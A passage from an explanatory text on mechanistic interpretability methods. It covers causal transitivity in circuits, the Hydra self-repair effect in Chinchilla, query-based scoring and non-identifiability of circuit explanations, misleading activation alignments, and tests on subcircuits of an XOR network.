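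Mueller suggests that chains would be transitive if the middle link were a whole residual vector, through which all information passes. The second condition alone isn't enough, though. In the AND network on (0,0), all information passes through the pair (A, B). Changing X1 changes the pair, and changing the pair to (1,1) changes Y. But changing X1 alone gives (1,0), for which Y is still 0, so the first condition fails.

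Researchers who include only components that affect the final output in a circuit may therefore leave out the steps that build an important component. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier team's circuit for this task contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence", with nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

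The new search also found features for numbered citations, which probably reflected the text in the dataset more than how the model counts. A circuit that kept every local dependence would be too large to understand. Mueller recommends keeping some of these dependences, using varied data to filter out the incidental ones, and reading each arrow as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

### Self-repair in a language model

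McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that a language model partly compensated for damage to its layers. They named this the Hydra effect. An earlier team had seen similar compensation by "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 small.

The test used a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as an athlete's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways, both based on the score of the unaltered model's top token. For the direct effect, they applied the model's output matrix to the layer's own contribution, which shows what the layer adds if nothing else changes. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's values with those from 15 other prompts and recomputed the later layers.

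For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, and the two measures correlated poorly except in late layers. This was unexpected, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers, making the total effect at least as large as the direct effect. The network with a backup is an extreme case, since zeroing M on X = 1 has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0.

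McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effects of later layers before and after each ablation to find out which layers were compensating. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the top token, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Ablating a layer that directly contributed 2 points would therefore lower the score by only about 0.6 points.

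The MLP response is a different mechanism from a backup. In a toy model from the same paper, a later unit subtracts whatever an earlier unit adds, so the output is 0 with or without the earlier unit. The earlier unit has a large direct effect and zero total effect, but no other unit replaces its function. A gap between direct and total effects therefore does not by itself show redundancy. This matters for the Chinchilla results because the response shifted from attention to MLPs with depth. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated attention layer predicted 92 per cent of the variance in the later layers' response, and nearly all of that response came from MLPs.

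The earlier team suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Chinchilla's developers did not use dropout, so it can't be the only explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculated that ordinary training might sometimes break components and reward robustness, but they did not test this. They studied one model on one kind of prompt, and ablated whole layers instead of heads or features. Their replacement values also came from other prompts, so unnatural combinations of activations may have caused some of the response.

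Later work disagrees on how to classify the finding. Mueller treats it as preemption, because the second component acts only when the first is missing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it under overdetermination, as a reason that searches for circuits can have several correct answers. McGrath and colleagues themselves asked whether the layer that acts in the intact network is responsible, or the parts that compensate, and suggested using actual causation to decide. If one holds all the later layers at their recorded values, the test for actual causation measures the direct effect of the layer that acted, and so identifies that layer as responsible.

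### Scoring explanations by the queries they answer

The effect of changing a component has one exact value once the researcher has specified the change. The claim that the mechanism is located in that component goes further. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a framework for such claims that treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network. The researcher chooses three things:

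- A distribution μ over causal queries, such as what the output would be after forcing a certain activation.
- A class of admissible explanations, such as circuits, linear probes or algorithms.
- An error measure D, which compares an explanation's answer with the network's.

The score of an explanation e is its average error over the queries,

L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)].

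A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation e has the lowest score L(e), apart from differences the researcher chose in advance to ignore. Existing measures are special cases of this score. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e) when the queries swap activations between runs and the error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

The paper's theorem about the copy network shows how the choice of queries matters. The candidate explanations are circuits that keep some hidden units and fix the others at 0. If a query forces a unit that the circuit has fixed at 0, the circuit's answer does not change. The table gives each circuit's probability of error when X equals 1 with probability 1/2.

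| Query | Neither unit | A only | B only | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing altered | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output under do(A=1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output under do(B=1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output under do(A=0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output under do(B=0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

On unaltered runs, the circuits with A only, B only and both units all make no errors. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units but doesn't choose between the other two. No other preference that treats the units alike can choose between them either, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. If we add the queries that force a single unit, only the circuit with both units makes no errors.

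The last two rows also change how to read the null result at the start of this section, where forcing A to 0 when X is 1 left the output at 1. In the circuit with only A, the output would have turned off. The result is therefore evidence against A working alone, though it first looked like evidence that A does nothing.

All the errors that break the tie occur in the off-support states where A and B differ. If a researcher excludes queries about those states, the three circuits remain tied, and it is appropriate to report every tied circuit, as the paper recommends.

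Researchers using the framework can still choose queries or candidates that favour the explanation they prefer, though they are expected to state the choice. In the ideal case where some candidate answers every query exactly, removing queries can add candidates to the tie but cannot remove any. A critic might still hold that a network implements one true algorithm, whatever queries anyone chooses. According to the paper, this view could be right, but a researcher who holds it needs evidence that singles out that algorithm.

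### How many explanations can fit

Suppose the copy network is extended to ten hidden units, all equal to X, with an output that is on if any unit is on. Every circuit that keeps at least one unit gives the right output on unaltered runs, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 candidates. Adding all ten single-unit zero ablations rules out only the ten circuits with exactly one unit, which leaves 1,013, because a circuit with two or more units still gives the right output when one is ablated.

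Forcing units to 1 distinguishes the candidate circuits far better. On X = 0, turning on one unit turns the output on, and only a circuit that keeps that unit predicts this. Ten such interventions rule out all but one circuit. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee success with fewer, because distinguishing C candidates with yes-or-no interventions takes at least log₂ C of them in the worst case, which rounds up to 10 here.

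This example is easy because we can see in advance which interventions will separate the circuits. In a larger network, two pathways may be redundant on some inputs but not others, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding interventions that separate circuits as an open problem.

Trained networks can have the same problem without anyone building in duplicates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that in 2025 Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for explanations of very small networks and found many incompatible ones, even for networks with random weights. This happened both when they found a circuit and then interpreted it, and when they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Many circuits remained even when the search required circuits to be minimal as well as faithful. Exhaustive searches are possible only in tiny networks, so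 these results do not show how many explanations fit a particular behaviour of a large model.

### When the alignment does the computing

Tests that swap activations between runs can also fail to distinguish between incompatible algorithms if the researcher may match an algorithm's variables to activations in any way. For example, one candidate algorithm for the AND network checks whether the two input bits are equal, stores the result as E, and outputs E AND X1. This algorithm gives the right answer on every input, but the network never compares the bits, since its hidden units only copy them.

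Suppose that the researcher nevertheless reads E from the hidden layer as "A equals B" and reads X1 from A. To set E without changing X1, the researcher changes only B, making it equal to A for E = 1 and different from A for E = 0. With the base input (1,0) and the source input (0,0), the swap sets E to 1 and leaves X1 at 1, so the algorithm predicts 1. In the network, B changes from 0 to 1, and the output is also 1. The algorithm and the network agree for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so the false algorithm has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. The researcher's rule for reading and setting E performs the comparison.

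This match is impossible if the researcher can only swap along one fixed direction of activation space. With base (1,1) and source (0,0), the algorithm predicts an output of 1, so the direction must be one that leaves A + B unchanged. But a swap along such a direction cannot change the output to 1 for base (1,0) and source (1,1), where the algorithm also predicts 1.

The trick requires only that each input has its own activation vector and that the unaltered network gives the right answers, so it also works when the hidden layer has random weights. Sutter and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2025. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that they showed existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. A high score is therefore informative only if the permitted alignments are simple enough that they could have failed. One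 option is to permit only linear alignments, but this assumes that networks represent their variables linearly.

### Scoring subcircuits in an XOR network

The 2026 blog series "Which Circuit is it?" examines whether moving from observations to interventions and then to counterfactuals can identify a single circuit. It studies a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of two units each. Several of the network's subcircuits give the right output on all four inputs. Comparing outputs on noisy or unusual inputs did not settle the choice between the two leading candidates, subcircuits 34 and 44.

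The third post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, compares the two under interventions. When the experimenters forced units inside the subcircuits to ordinary values, number 34 predicted the full network's response slightly better. Extreme values inside the subcircuits did not help, probably because the units' activation function levels off. If the subcircuits were complete, forcing units outside them should have had little effect on the output. This held for ordinary values, but both candidates failed at extreme ones. The post concludes that the boundary around a subcircuit "leaks", though a failure at extreme values may reveal little about normal operation.

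The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swaps activations between a clean run and a corrupted run, and scores each subcircuit on four questions:

- Sufficiency: do the subcircuit's clean values restore the clean output in the corrupted run?
- Necessity: do its corrupted values disrupt the output in the clean run?
- Completeness: do the clean values of everything outside the subcircuit fail to restore the output in the corrupted run?
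- Independence: does the clean output survive corrupted values outside the subcircuit?

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Number 34 alone had the highest scores for completeness and independence.

In the copy network, the circuit that keeps both units passes all four tests. The circuit with A only gives mixed results, which depend on which run counts as clean:

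| Test of the circuit with A only | Clean X = 1, corrupted X = 0 | Clean X = 0, corrupted X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Pass | Fail |
| Necessity | Fail | Pass |
| Completeness | Fail | Pass |
| Independence | Pass | Fail |

Necessity and completeness match here because both tests leave the circuit corrupted and the units outside it clean. Sufficiency and independence match for a similar reason, so with a single hidden layer the four tests amount to two. The tests in each pair can differ in a deeper network, because units that the experimenter has not replaced respond to the ones that have changed.

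Even so, the tests did not identify a unique explanation. Subcircuit 34 specifies which units to keep but not which connections among them, and the leading versions, which differ only in those connections, all had the same scores. If the tests replace only whole units, this tie is unavoidable, because versions with the same units call for the same replacements. Path patching could distinguish some of these versions, since it tests individual connections. The post instead proposes examining the network's weights.
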